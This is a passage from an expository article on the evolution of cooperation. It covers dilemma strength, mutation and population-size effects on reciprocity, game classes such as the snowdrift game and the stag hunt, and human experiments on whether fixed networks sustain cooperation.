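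Baek and colleagues also let players cooperate with any probability in response to the other player's last move. Under weak selection, the most successful strategy was generous only when c/b was below 1/4 (r < 1/3). Results like these supported the view that repetition produces much cooperation only when c/b is low, although the rule for tit-for-tat sets a far higher limit on c/b.

### Frequent mutation and large populations

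Assuming that mutation is rare makes such calculations much faster. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) dropped this assumption, citing experiments in which people often try new strategies. They simulated repeated donation games under the Fermi rule with β = 10. When mutation was very rare, there was little cooperation above c/b = 0.5 (r = 1). When players adopted a random strategy in 1% of updates, cooperation was high above this value too, in populations of 100 and 200.

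Tkadlec and colleagues explain the change with a model of three strategies: always defect, always cooperate, and a version of tit-for-tat that forgives 10% of defections. The cost of cooperating was 0.7 of the benefit, so r = 2.33, and the population had 100 players. Players cooperated about 90% of the time when the mutation rate was between 0.025 and 0.063, but almost never when it was below 0.004.

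Frequent mutation helps cooperation in two ways. It keeps adding generous tit-for-tat players to a population of defectors, so they are more likely to become common enough to get higher payoffs than the defectors. It also keeps adding a few defectors to a cooperative population, which makes unconditional cooperators do worse than generous tit-for-tat and keeps them rare. Without defectors, the two strategies do equally well, and unconditional cooperators can increase by chance until the population is easy to exploit.

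These simulations paired every player with every other, which limited the population size. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, published in August 2026, Nowak let each player choose only one partner per generation, which allowed simulations of up to 100,000 players. The game repeated endlessly, and players could remember one or two rounds.

At c/b = 0.95 (r = 19) and β = 100, a population of 1,000 players with one-round memory was highly cooperative more than 90% of the time when the mutation rate was between about 0.0003 and 0.04. Below a rate of 0.0001, the population spent more time in defection than in cooperation. With 100 players, cooperation peaked at a mutation rate of about 0.014, but the peak was much lower and narrower than with 1,000.

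The effect of population size is also clear for players with two-round memory at r = 20:

| Players | Mutation rate | Median cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.99 |

Nowak measured how long populations stayed in cooperation and in defection at r = 19, with β = 10. At low mutation rates, defection lasted about 80,000 generations in a population of 1,000 and 270,000 generations in a population of 100, because the strategies that could end it seldom appeared. At a rate of about 0.005, it lasted only a few hundred generations. Higher mutation rates always shortened cooperation in the population of 100. In the population of 1,000, a rate of about 0.0003 lengthened cooperation to about 50,000 generations, about 2.5 times as long as at very low rates.

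The high thresholds in these simulations are consistent with the rule for repetition. When a game has no last round, w is 1, and tit-for-tat resists defectors at any r. In Nowak's simulations, evolution also reached cooperation at high values of r and kept it most of the time. The results were much the same when games ended with probability 0.001 after each round, for which the rule still gives a limit of r = 999.

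Cooperation also depended on the strength of selection, β. When β was very low, payoffs had too little effect, and when it was very high, populations of defectors became hard to escape. At β = 10,000, a population of 100 was cooperative at most about 15% of the time. The most demanding games needed larger populations. At c/b = 0.99 (r = 99) and β = 10, cooperation failed completely with fewer than about 2,500 players but reached 91% with 100,000. In populations of up to 10,000, cooperation survived at c/b = 0.997 (r = 332) but collapsed at 0.998 (r = 499). Stronger selection cannot make up for the shrinking gain from mutual cooperation, because it also magnifies the gain from exploiting a cooperator, which does not shrink.

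How much cooperation evolves also depends on which strategies mutation tends to produce. In Nowak's simulations, mutation often produced strategies that almost always or almost never cooperate after a given outcome. Cooperation fell greatly when all the probabilities of cooperating were instead drawn evenly between 0 and 1. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tested other plausible mutation patterns in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a strategy mutates into some strategies more easily than others. These patterns produced less cooperation than the usual assumption that all strategies are equally likely to arise.

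In all these models, a complete strategy such as tit-for-tat can appear in a single mutation. An organism may instead need several steps to evolve the ability to recognise a partner, remember its behaviour and respond to it. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots evolved to help clones of themselves but not unrelated partners. Reciprocity between unrelated robots lasted once introduced, but it never evolved on its own.

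## Is r enough for other social dilemmas?

One number describes a donation game because a defector saves the same amount, c, against everyone. In most other games the gain from defecting depends on what the other player does. It is T − R against a cooperator and P − S against a defector. Wang, Kokubo and colleagues (2015), in *Universal scaling for the dilemma strength in evolutionary games*, divide both gains by R − P, the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection:

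D_g′ = (T − R)/(R − P) and D_r′ = (P − S)/(R − P).

D_g′ measures the temptation to exploit a cooperator, and D_r′ the fear of being exploited by a defector. Physicists call them the gamble-intending and risk-averting dilemma strengths. *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* (2024) calls the underlying payoff differences greed and fear.

Subtracting P from every payoff and dividing by R − P turns any game with R > P into one with R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + D_g′ and S = −D_r′. Donation games lie on the line D_g′ = D_r′ = r. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, D_r′ is 0 and D_g′ is T − 1.

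### Four classes of game

Suppose that a fraction x of a large well-mixed population cooperates. Cooperators then earn more than defectors if

x D_g′ + (1 − x) D_r′ < 0.

Temptation matters most when cooperators are common, and fear matters most when they are rare. The signs of the two numbers give four classes of game:

- In the prisoner's dilemma both are positive. Defectors always earn more, and cooperators die out.
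- In the snowdrift game, also called chicken or hawk-dove, only D_g′ is positive. Whichever strategy is rare earns more, so the two coexist.
- In the stag hunt only D_r′ is positive. Whichever strategy is common earns more, so the outcome depends on the starting mixture.
- In the harmony game both are negative, and cooperators take over.

In the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, the two strategies earn the same when x = D_r′/(D_r′ − D_g′). This is a stable mixture in the snowdrift game and a tipping point in the stag hunt.

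| Game | T, R, P, S | D_g′ | D_r′ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 | 3, 2, 0, −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Axelrod's payoffs | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Weak dilemma, T = 1.5 | 1.5, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Border with snowdrift |
| Clearing a snowdrift | 3, 2.5, 0, 2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | Snowdrift |
| Hunting a stag or a hare | 3, 4, 2, 0 | −0.5 | 1 | Stag hunt |
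| Tit-for-tat or constant defection, r = 0.5, w = 0.8 | 1.5, 5, 0, −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.1 | Stag hunt |
| Donation game, b = 3, c = −1 | 3, 4, 0, 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | Harmony |

Axelrod's game has no single r because its temptation matches that of a donation game with r = 1, while its fear matches that of one with r = 0.5. The donation game and the weak dilemma in the table have the same temptation, but the weak dilemma has no fear. If half the players cooperate at the start, about 2% still cooperate after 100 units of time in the weak dilemma, compared with a fraction of about 2 × 10⁻²² in the donation game. Cooperation declines more slowly in the weak dilemma because a cooperator's disadvantage shrinks as cooperators become rare. The absence of fear also explains much of the gap between the two games in Ichinose and Sayama's simulations on scale-free networks.

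The four classes assume that R is greater than P. Yamamoto, Ito and colleagues (2019), in *A single 'weight-lifting' game covers all kinds of games*, add a fifth, trivial defection, in which mutual defection is better than mutual cooperation. In their game two players have a load to carry. A cooperator lifts, at a cost c, and a defector only pretends to. Success is worth b more than failure to each player, and its probability depends on how many of them lift. If one lifter raises the probability by Δ₁ and another raises it by a further Δ₂, then

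D_g′ = (c − bΔ₂)/(bΔ₁ + bΔ₂ − c) and D_r′ = (c − bΔ₁)/(bΔ₁ + bΔ₂ − c).

With b = 5 and c = 1, changing only the chance of success produces all five classes:

| Chance of success with 0, 1 and 2 lifters | D_g′ | D_r′ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.15, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0, 0.9, 1 | 0.125 | −0.875 | Snowdrift |
| 0, 0.1, 1 | −0.875 | 0.125 | Stag hunt |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | −0.375 | −0.375 | Harmony |
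| 0, 0.05, 0.1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | Trivial defection |

A load that one person can carry gives a snowdrift game, and a load that needs two gives a stag hunt. The last row looks like a harmony game because R − P is negative, which reverses both signs. A negative r can mislead in the same way. If b is positive, a value below −1 means that the cost exceeds the benefit, not that helping benefits the helper.

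### Why the differences had to be scaled

Earlier work measured the two dilemmas by T − R and P − S without dividing by R − P. These differences are enough in an infinite well-mixed population, where they determine the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors at every fraction x of cooperators. Wang and colleagues replaced them because the same differences can lead to different outcomes once the model includes kinship, repetition or a network.

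Two donation games with c = 1, one with b = 3 and the other with b = 30, both have T − R = P − S = 1, but r is 0.5 in the first and 0.034 in the second. If each player meets its own type with probability α and a random player otherwise, cooperators do better than defectors when αb > c. At α = 0.1, cooperators lose in the first game and win in the second, although the unscaled differences are identical.

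Tudge and Brede (2015), in *A Tale of Two Theorems*, explain this with a short proof. Raising b from 3 to 30 adds 27 to R and T, the two payoffs a player can get from a cooperator. In a random mixture, both types meet cooperators equally often, so the extra 27 gives neither an advantage. When like meets like, cooperators collect it more often than defectors. The scaled numbers stay the same only under changes that add the same constant to all four payoffs or multiply them all by the same positive constant. These changes never alter which type is ahead, whatever α is.

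Writing out the payoffs in this model shows what replaces the threshold for r. Cooperators increase when

x D_g′ + (1 − x) D_r′ < α/(1 − α).

In a donation game the left side is always r, so the condition is r < α/(1 − α). For Axelrod's payoffs the left side rises from 0.5 when cooperators are rare to 1 when they are common. Cooperators die out if α is below 1/3 and take over if it is above 1/2. In between, they stably coexist with defectors, which cannot happen in a donation game in this model. At α = 0.4, cooperators settle at a third of the population.

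Chance adds another reason to scale. With i cooperators in a well-mixed population of N, a defector's lead over a cooperator is

[i(T − R) + (N − i)(P − S) + (R − P)]/(N − 1).

Mobilia (2015), in *Re-parametrizing the dilemmas*, points out that evolutionary stability in a finite population also requires selection to oppose a takeover by a single mutant. The unscaled differences T − R and P − S do not determine whether this condition holds.

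Wang and colleagues proved that in an infinite well-mixed population, the conditions for evolutionary stability and the position of any mixed equilibrium depend only on D_g′ and D_r′ under all five of Nowak's mechanisms. They obtained a similar result for fixation probabilities in finite well-mixed populations. In their simulations, D_g′ and D_r′ were also enough on spatial networks, except highly heterogeneous ones. This exception makes sense if players add up their payoffs, because subtracting P from every payoff, the first step in scaling, then changes the totals of well-connected players more than those of others.

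In one of several published comments on the paper, Mobilia asked whether the approach extends to asymmetric games and to more strategies, whether it can give stability conditions for selection of any strength, and whether it works with zealots, who never change strategy. Tudge and Brede's proof partly answers the question about more strategies because it holds for any number of strategies. However, a three-strategy game has nine payoffs, and scaling removes only two, leaving seven. Stronger selection adds a parameter even with two strategies, because under the Fermi rule the result also depends on κ/(R − P).

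Sánchez (2015), in *Theory must be informed by experiments (and back)*, argued that people do not choose by comparing payoffs with their neighbours, so models based on such comparisons cannot explain human cooperation. He added that Wang and colleagues had cited an experiment on heterogeneous networks as evidence that these networks support cooperation, when it had reported the opposite. Arranz and Traulsen (2015) also commented, in *Mathematical universality and direct applicability of evolutionary games*, and Wang and colleagues replied in *Dilemma strength as a framework for advancing evolutionary game theory* (2015).

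### How each mechanism moves a game

A mechanism such as kinship changes a game's payoff table, which moves the game to a new point in the plane of D_g′ and D_r′. Ito and Tanimoto (2018), in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, mapped these moves using Taylor and Nowak's tables. The payoffs in those tables simplify to the formulas below, which use the same symbols as the rules for r: w for the chance of another round, g for relatedness, m groups of up to n players, and k neighbours. The last column starts from Axelrod's game, where D_g′ = 1 and D_r′ = 0.5.

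| Mechanism | New D_g′ | New D_r′ | Axelrod's game becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | (1 − w)D_g′ − w | (1 − w)D_r′ | w = 0.6: −0.2 and 0.2, stag hunt |
| Kinship | [D_g′ − g(1 + D_r′)]/(1 + g) | [D_r′ − g(1 + D_g′)]/(1 + g) | g = 0.5: 0.17 and −0.33, snowdrift |
| Group competition | (nD_g′ − m)/(m + n) | (nD_r′ − m)/(m + n) | 15 groups of 20: 0.14 and −0.14, snowdrift |
| Network (death-birth) | D_g′ − H | D_r′ − H | k = 3: 0.63 and 0.13, prisoner's dilemma |

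For networks, H = (k − D_g′ − D_r′)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)].

Kinship, group competition and networks change D_g′ and D_r′ equally, so a donation game stays on the line D_g′ = D_r′. It moves directly from the prisoner's dilemma to harmony, and a single value of r separates the two. Repetition can make D_g′ negative but only shrinks D_r′, which stays positive. A repeated donation game can therefore become a stag hunt, in which tit-for-tat can resist defectors but cannot invade a population of them.

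Ito and Tanimoto first reported that reputation never changes a game's class, but they withdrew that claim in their 2020 correction. Reputation moves a game just as repetition does, with q in place of w.

Different models of a mechanism can give the same result for the donation game but different results for other games. Adding half of a relative's payoff to one's own (g = 0.5) and meeting one's own type half the time (α = 0.5) both give a threshold of r = 1 in the donation game. In Axelrod's game, the first leads to a mixture with two-thirds cooperators and the second leads to full cooperation.

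Ito and Tanimoto conclude that reducing temptation promotes cooperation more effectively than reducing fear. The vaccination model in *Evolving cognitive environment drives critical transitions in voluntary vaccination dynamics* supports this conclusion. Prisoner's dilemmas and snowdrift games gave very similar outcomes, as did harmony games and stag hunts, so the sign of D_g′ mattered far more than the sign of D_r′. This is partly because the payoffs that depend on D_g′ arose more often. About 40–60% of people avoided infection without a vaccine, while only 5–15% caught the disease despite having one.

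The conclusion doesn't hold for rare cooperators. The weak-selection criterion for a lone cooperator in a large well-mixed population, R + 2S > T + 2P, can be written as D_g′ + 2D_r′ < 0, so fear (D_r′) counts twice as much as temptation (D_g′).

The value of a payoff may also depend on who receives it. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Dynamic utility*, assume that a player values a gain as the logarithm of the proportional growth in its wealth. With R = 3 and P = 2, a donation game with r = 1 has T = 4 and S = 1. For a player whose wealth is 1, taking logarithms gives a game with D_g′ = 0.78 and D_r′ = 1.41. Exploiting others becomes less attractive and being exploited becomes worse, especially for poor players. The class of the game doesn't change, because a logarithm preserves the order of the payoffs. But D_g′ and D_r′ are no longer equal, so r describes the game only if selection acts on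 the payoffs themselves.

### What a threshold for r predicts

Under weak selection, a threshold measured with the donation game can settle the outcome of other games as well. Richter (2019), in *Relationships between dilemma strength and fixation properties in coevolutionary games*, combined the scaled pair with Chen and colleagues' results for regular networks. With death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation over defection if

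σ > 1 + D_g′ + D_r′,

where σ, the structure coefficient, depends on the network and on where the first cooperators stand but not on the payoffs. For a single cooperator, σ = [(k + 1)N − 4k]/[(k − 1)N].

Temptation and fear enter only through their sum, so the rule can be restated in terms of r. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* gives the critical benefit-to-cost ratio of the donation game as (σ + 1)/(σ − 1), which means r* = (σ − 1)/2. The condition becomes

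(D_g′ + D_r′)/2 < r*.

The average of the two dilemma strengths replaces r, so cooperation is favoured when that average is below r*. On a large network with four neighbours per player, r* is 1/3, so cooperation is favoured in a weak dilemma if T is below 5/3. In Axelrod's game the average is 0.75, so cooperation is favoured on a large ring, where r* = 1, but not with three neighbours, where r* = 1/2.

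Richter calculated σ for every arrangement of cooperators on several networks of 12 players. A single cooperator on any such network with three neighbours per player has σ = 1.5. The best arrangement of four cooperators on the Frucht graph raises σ to 1.71, and the best arrangement of five on another such network raises it to 1.92. These three values of σ correspond to r* values of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.46. Among prisoner's dilemmas with both numbers between 0 and 1, the favourable share rises from 12.5% for a single cooperator to 42% for the best arrangement of five.

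This shortcut applies only to comparing cooperation with defection under weak selection, not to the survival thresholds in lattice simulations, where temptation and fear can have separate effects.

### The snowdrift game

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a drift. Each gains b if someone clears the road. The work costs c, which they share if both shovel, so R = b − c/2, S = b − c, T = b and P = 0. If one driver stays in the car, the other does better to shovel alone than to remain stuck. EvoLudo, Hauert's collection of interactive tutorials, gives a biological version in which cells make a costly enzyme that releases food for all. A cell that cannot live off its neighbours' enzyme does better by making its own.

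The scaled numbers are

D_g′ = c/(2b − c) = s and D_r′ = s − 1.

One ratio is also enough for the snowdrift game, s = c/(2b − c). Many papers call it r, but it differs from the donation game's r = c/(b − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, s is 0.2 and r is 0.5. As c approaches b, s approaches 1 while r grows without limit. A well-mixed population playing the snowdrift game settles at a fraction 1 − s of cooperators, so cooperation survives for every s below 1 without any supporting mechanism.

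Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that spatial structure often lowers this fraction, although clustering might be expected to raise it. According to EvoLudo, a lattice promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when r is small but inhibits it in the snowdrift game.

Spatial structure can reduce cooperation, as the payoffs of a lone cooperator on a square lattice show. In rescaled payoffs, it earns 4(1 − s) from its four defecting neighbours, and each of them earns 1 + s from it and nothing from anyone else. If s exceeds 0.6, the cooperator earns less than its neighbours, so it soon switches to defection when players copy better performers. In a well-mixed population, a rare cooperator competes mostly with defectors who have not met a cooperator, and it earns more than they do at every s below 1. At s = 0.7, a well-mixed population keeps 30% cooperators, while a lone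 cooperator on the lattice usually disappears.

Spatial structure need not harm cooperation under other update rules. With death-birth updating and weak selection, the average of D_g′ and D_r′ is s − 1/2, so selection favours cooperation over defection if s < 1/2 + 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of neighbours. With four neighbours the limit is 0.83, compared with 0.5 in a large well-mixed population.

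### Measuring what defection costs

D_g′ and D_r′ apply only to games with two players and two strategies. Arefin, Kabir and colleagues propose a measure for more complicated cases in *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* (2020). The social efficiency deficit is the highest average payoff that a population could reach, minus the average payoff at its evolutionary equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, they average the equilibrium payoff over the possible starting points.

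In a donation game the deficit is b − c, the payoff gap between full cooperation and full defection, so r is the cost divided by the deficit. For a fixed cost, a larger deficit means a weaker dilemma. Arefin and colleagues infer that policymakers should increase the deficit so that a small incentive is enough to move a population to cooperation.

Unlike r, the deficit depends on the unit of payoff. It is 2 when b = 3 and c = 1, and 20 when b = 30 and c = 10, although r is 0.5 in both games. The public goods game has the same problem. Each of n players can contribute c, and the contributions are multiplied by F and shared equally among all n. If F is between 1 and n, nobody contributes at equilibrium and the deficit is (F − 1)c. A contributor loses c(1 − F/n) whatever the others do, so the cost relative to the net gain from mutual cooperation is

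(n − F)/[n(F − 1)].

With five players and F = 3, this ratio is 0.2 for any c. Raising the contribution from 1 to 10 raises the deficit from 2 to 20 without making contributing any more worthwhile. Arefin and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the contribution affects only how fast the population changes. Raising F above n does remove the dilemma, because contributors then get back more than they put in.

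For the snowdrift game, they use payoffs of 0 for mutual defection, R for mutual cooperation, Δ for a cooperator who meets a defector, and R + Δ for that defector. Half the population cooperates at equilibrium. If R is less than 2Δ, full cooperation is not the best outcome, because a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators. With R = 1.5 and Δ = 1, the average payoff is 1.25 at equilibrium, 1.5 under full cooperation and 1.53 when 87.5% cooperate, so the deficit is 1.53 − 1.25 = 0.28. For a fixed Δ, the deficit again grows as the dilemma weakens.

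In the version with two drivers, the relationship is reversed, and a larger deficit accompanies a stronger temptation to leave the shovelling to the other driver. Full cooperation is best, and the deficit is cs/2. With c = 1, the deficit is 0.1 at b = 3, where s = 0.2, and 0.42 at b = 1.1, where s = 0.83. The deficit therefore can't serve as a general measure of how easily cooperation evolves.

Its advantage is that one can calculate it where no ratio exists. In Arefin and colleagues' vaccination model, people decide whether to get vaccinated after seeing how they and their neighbours fared in the last epidemic. A vaccine costs less than an infection but doesn't always work. Depending on its price and efficacy, the deficit is zero in three very different situations:

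- The vaccine is so poor or so expensive that nobody takes it.
- The vaccine is so cheap that everybody takes it, although it gives limited protection.
- The vaccine is so cheap and effective that partial coverage prevents an epidemic.

The deficit is largest next to these regions, where a vaccine is slightly too expensive for its efficacy. Around some of these peaks, a small price cut or subsidy is enough to get everyone vaccinated or to prevent the epidemic. It can also be worth accepting a higher price for better efficacy, or lower efficacy for a lower price, to get there. A deficit of zero means only that people's choices already give the highest average payoff. In the first of the three situations, the deficit is zero even though the epidemic is at its worst.

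## Do people cooperate more when r is below the threshold?

People cooperated more when r was below the threshold in a large 2014 experiment that varied both the payoffs and the number of neighbours. In most other experiments, a fixed network made no difference to cooperation, but nearly all of those used games with r above the threshold.

In these experiments, each player sits at a computer and has a place on a virtual network. In every round, players either cooperate with all their neighbours or defect against all of them. In most experiments, they then see what each neighbour did and earned. In a control condition, the computer moves everyone to a new random position before each round, so players keep the same number of neighbours but meet different people. If a fixed network helps cooperators, players should cooperate more on it than in the control.

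### Fixed networks that made no difference

For *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Arne Traulsen and colleagues recruited 400 biology students at three German universities, who played for 25 rounds in groups of 16 on a four-by-four lattice. Players kept their positions in 15 groups and changed positions every round in the other ten. The payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, in units of 10 cents. This is a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 1 added to every payoff, so r = 0.5.

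*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014) compared three experiments and found that cooperation fell from about 70% to about 15% on the fixed lattices, and just as far in the control groups. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed the data and found no significant difference between the lattice and control groups in cooperation, earnings or the way players changed their moves. The median player earned €15.40 on a fixed lattice and €15.00 in the control. Full cooperation would have paid €30 and full defection €10.

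Clusters of cooperators may need more room than 16 players provide. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, therefore placed 169 volunteers in Madrid on a 13-by-13 lattice with eight neighbours each. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and anyone who met a defector earned nothing. Cooperation began above 50% and settled near 20% after some 25 rounds. When the same people then played with shuffled positions, cooperation stayed around 20%. When they returned to a fixed lattice, it started at 32% and fell to the same level. The researchers also simulated Nowak and May's copying rule with these payoffs on a lattice of this size. The simulated populations ended with either no cooperators or almost all cooperators, never with the 20% seen in the experiment.

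In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) ran the game with 1,229 pupils from 42 high schools around Zaragoza. They put 625 on a 25-by-25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. Simulations had suggested that hubs, the players with many neighbours, would help cooperators. Over 51 rounds, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks, along nearly identical curves.

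Both Spanish experiments used the weak prisoner's dilemma, which strictly speaking has no r. Under weak selection, r can be replaced by the average of D_g′ (3/7) and D_r′ (0), which is 0.21.

The Spanish controls are also weaker than the German ones, which used people who had not played before. The Spanish shuffled rounds came after the fixed ones and involved the same players, who had already learned to expect defection. This could hide or exaggerate an effect of the network.

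Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, compared five network shapes instead of shuffling the network. Groups of 24 people, recruited online, played ten rounds of a public goods game in which everyone had five neighbours. The networks ranged from four separate, fully linked groups of six to a random network, where only about 9% of pairs of a player's neighbours were linked to each other. Average contributions did not differ significantly between the five networks.

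Suri and Watts then added artificial players who always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. Only their direct neighbours responded, and these neighbours were as likely to cut their contributions beside a low contributor as to raise them beside a high one. Clustering therefore helped generous and ungenerous behaviour equally.

### Varying the payoffs and the number of neighbours

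Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that these experiments had used the wrong games. Theory predicts that a network helps cooperators only when b/c > k, so they tested cases on both sides of that limit. Their players sat on rings and were linked to the nearest one, two or three people on each side. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points. The nine combinations compare with the large-network threshold, r* = 1/(k − 1), as follows:

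| | k = 2 (r* = 1) | k = 4 (r* = 0.333) | k = 6 (r* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| b/c = 2 (r = 1) | r at the threshold | r above | r above |
| b/c = 4 (r = 0.333) | r below | r at the threshold | r above |
| b/c = 6 (r = 0.2) | r below | r below | r at the threshold |

In a first experiment, 109 people at Yale University played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with k = 2 and r = 0.2. Cooperation stayed high on the fixed rings but declined when the computer shuffled positions. In the second half of the session, the odds of cooperating were 57% lower in the shuffled groups.

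The second experiment covered all nine combinations, plus shuffled controls for the three in which r was below the threshold. The 1,163 participants, recruited online, played 15 rounds in groups of about 24. Cooperation started at similar levels in all conditions. In the second half of the game, it levelled off where r was below the threshold and kept falling elsewhere. In the last round, the odds of cooperating were twice as high when r was below the threshold, enough to raise a cooperation rate of 40% to 57%. Shuffling the players cut the odds by 37%.

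A high b/c might encourage people to cooperate whatever the network. When Rand and colleagues controlled for b/c, the odds of cooperation were still 1.6 times as high below the threshold, but this result was only just significant (P = 0.047). Each extra unit of b/c also raised the odds by 14%. Their regression for the last round did not control separately for the number of neighbours, k, so it cannot fully distinguish a sharp threshold from a gradual decline as k increases.

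The location of the threshold is also approximate. Cooperation in the last round was no higher at b/c = k than below it, and was significantly higher above it. But b/c and k took only the values 2, 4 and 6, so the closest favourable games had b/c = k + 2, and any limit between k and k + 2 would fit about as well. Cooperation also did not increase with distance from the threshold. Among the three favourable combinations, the one nearest to the limit (b/c = 6, k = 4) ended with the most cooperation and the one furthest from it (b/c = 6, k = 2) with the least. With four groups per combination, this order may be due to chance.

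Players formed clusters when r was below the threshold. Assortment, the extra chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, averaged 0.14 in those games and about zero in the others. But 0.14 is still less than c/b, which was 0.17 or 0.25 in the favourable games, so cooperators did not earn more than defectors on average. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible lead over the group average, cooperators earned 0.24 less than defectors in the unfavourable games and 0.04 less in the favourable ones. The 0.04 gap was not significant.

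In theory, cooperators should have a higher average payoff once b/c exceeds k − 1, but in the experiment cooperation held steady without this advantage. The theory assumes that players never switch strategy spontaneously, but people do, which breaks up clusters.

### Did the earlier experiments use the wrong games?

Rand and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments had b/c, or its equivalent for other games, at or below the number of neighbours. The ratio was 3 with four neighbours in the German experiment, 5.67 with eight in Madrid and 2.67 with five in Suri and Watts's game. Cooperation declined in those experiments even though players met the same neighbours repeatedly, so repetition alone cannot explain why it persisted on the rings where b/c exceeded the number of neighbours.

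Two earlier experiments met the condition and still found no stable cooperation. In Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel's experiment, b/c was 5 and some players had four neighbours, but nobody told them the payoffs. Rand and colleagues suggest that these players tried out moves to learn the game, which would have broken up any clusters. They object that the other experiment, in Zaragoza, had only one network of each kind, and that teenagers may experiment more than adults. Having only one network of each kind limits the statistical conclusions, but it does not explain why cooperation halved among 625 people on a lattice where the theory favoured it.

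The German experimenters had also blamed exploration. A commentary on their results, *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), accepts that exploration stops neighbourhoods from supporting cooperation within the time an experiment can last. Rand and colleagues found that exploration depended on the game. A cooperator whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 14.1% of the time in the unfavourable games and 5.1% in the favourable ones. By their calculation, a 5.1% rate raises the required b/c from 2 to 3.35 with two neighbours (r* = 0.43) and from 4 to 4.99 with four (r* = 0.25). All three favourable games meet these higher requirements.

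Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, chose a game that satisfies r < r*. On four-by-four lattices, 144 people played 50 rounds with T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. This is a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, so r = 0.25, while r* for four neighbours is 0.333. They expected 45% to 60% cooperation, but it fell from 50% to around 30% within about ten rounds, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. They concluded that the condition r < r* may need revision.

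But 1/(k − 1) is the threshold for a large network. Chen's exact condition for regular networks requires b/c > 7 for 16 players with four neighbours each. The next table applies this condition to the main experiments, averaging D_g′ and D_r′ for the two weak dilemmas and using only connected networks for Suri and Watts.

| Experiment | Players per network | k | r or equivalent | r*, large network | r*, actual size | Cooperation |
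|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German lattices | 16 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | Fell |
| Madrid lattice | 169 | 8 | 0.21 | 0.143 | 0.129 | Fell |
| Zaragoza lattice | 625 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.333 | 0.329 | Fell |
| Suri and Watts | 24 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.146 | No effect of network |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.167 | Fell |
| Rand and colleagues, b/c = 6 | about 24 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.222 | Stable |

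At its actual size, Grujić and Lenaerts's game lies above the threshold, so the decline they observed agrees with the theory. The Zaragoza lattice is the only clear exception in the table. In Rand and colleagues' successful experiment with four neighbours, b/c was 6, only slightly above the exact limit of 5.5 for 24 players. Some sessions had as few as 15 players, and a b/c of 6 would not be enough with 20 or fewer.

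A later experiment supports the idea that fixed networks help cooperation. In *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments*, Li, Jusup and colleagues had people play for 50 rounds. According to Hokkaido University's summary, *Is punishment as effective as we think?*, defectors prevailed when opponents changed every round, while a cluster of cooperators survived when opponents stayed the same. Allowing players to punish one another did not increase cooperation.

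Language models have not reproduced the human result. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) tested models in networks similar to those in the human experiments. The models responded less than people do to others' actions, and often settled into a two-round cycle.

### Do players compare payoffs?

The derivation of b/c > k assumes that players copy neighbours who earn more, but the evidence that people do this is weak. In the Madrid, Zaragoza and German data, Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that a player's move matched the previous move of the best-paid player in the neighbourhood between 63% and 76% of the time. Players could match without imitating, because defectors usually earn the most, so anyone who defects appears to be copying the best-paid player. To test this, the researchers assigned players to random positions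 on the lattice in the data while keeping each player's sequence of moves. The matches were about as frequent, although these players could not have been copying their new neighbours.

A different rule fitted all three experiments. When more of their neighbours had cooperated, people who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again, but people who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate, and sometimes less. The Madrid researchers had called this moody conditional cooperation, because the response depends on the player's own last move, or mood. In the first part of their experiment, 125 of the 169 players behaved this way, 41 always or mostly defected and three always or mostly cooperated.

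In the German data, players switched more often when a neighbour who had made the opposite choice earned much more, as the Fermi rule predicts. But payoffs depend on the number of cooperating neighbours, and when Grujić and colleagues compared only players with the same number of them, the payoff difference no longer mattered. In simulations, moody players also produced a curve like the Fermi rule's, but players who followed the Fermi rule did not behave moodily.

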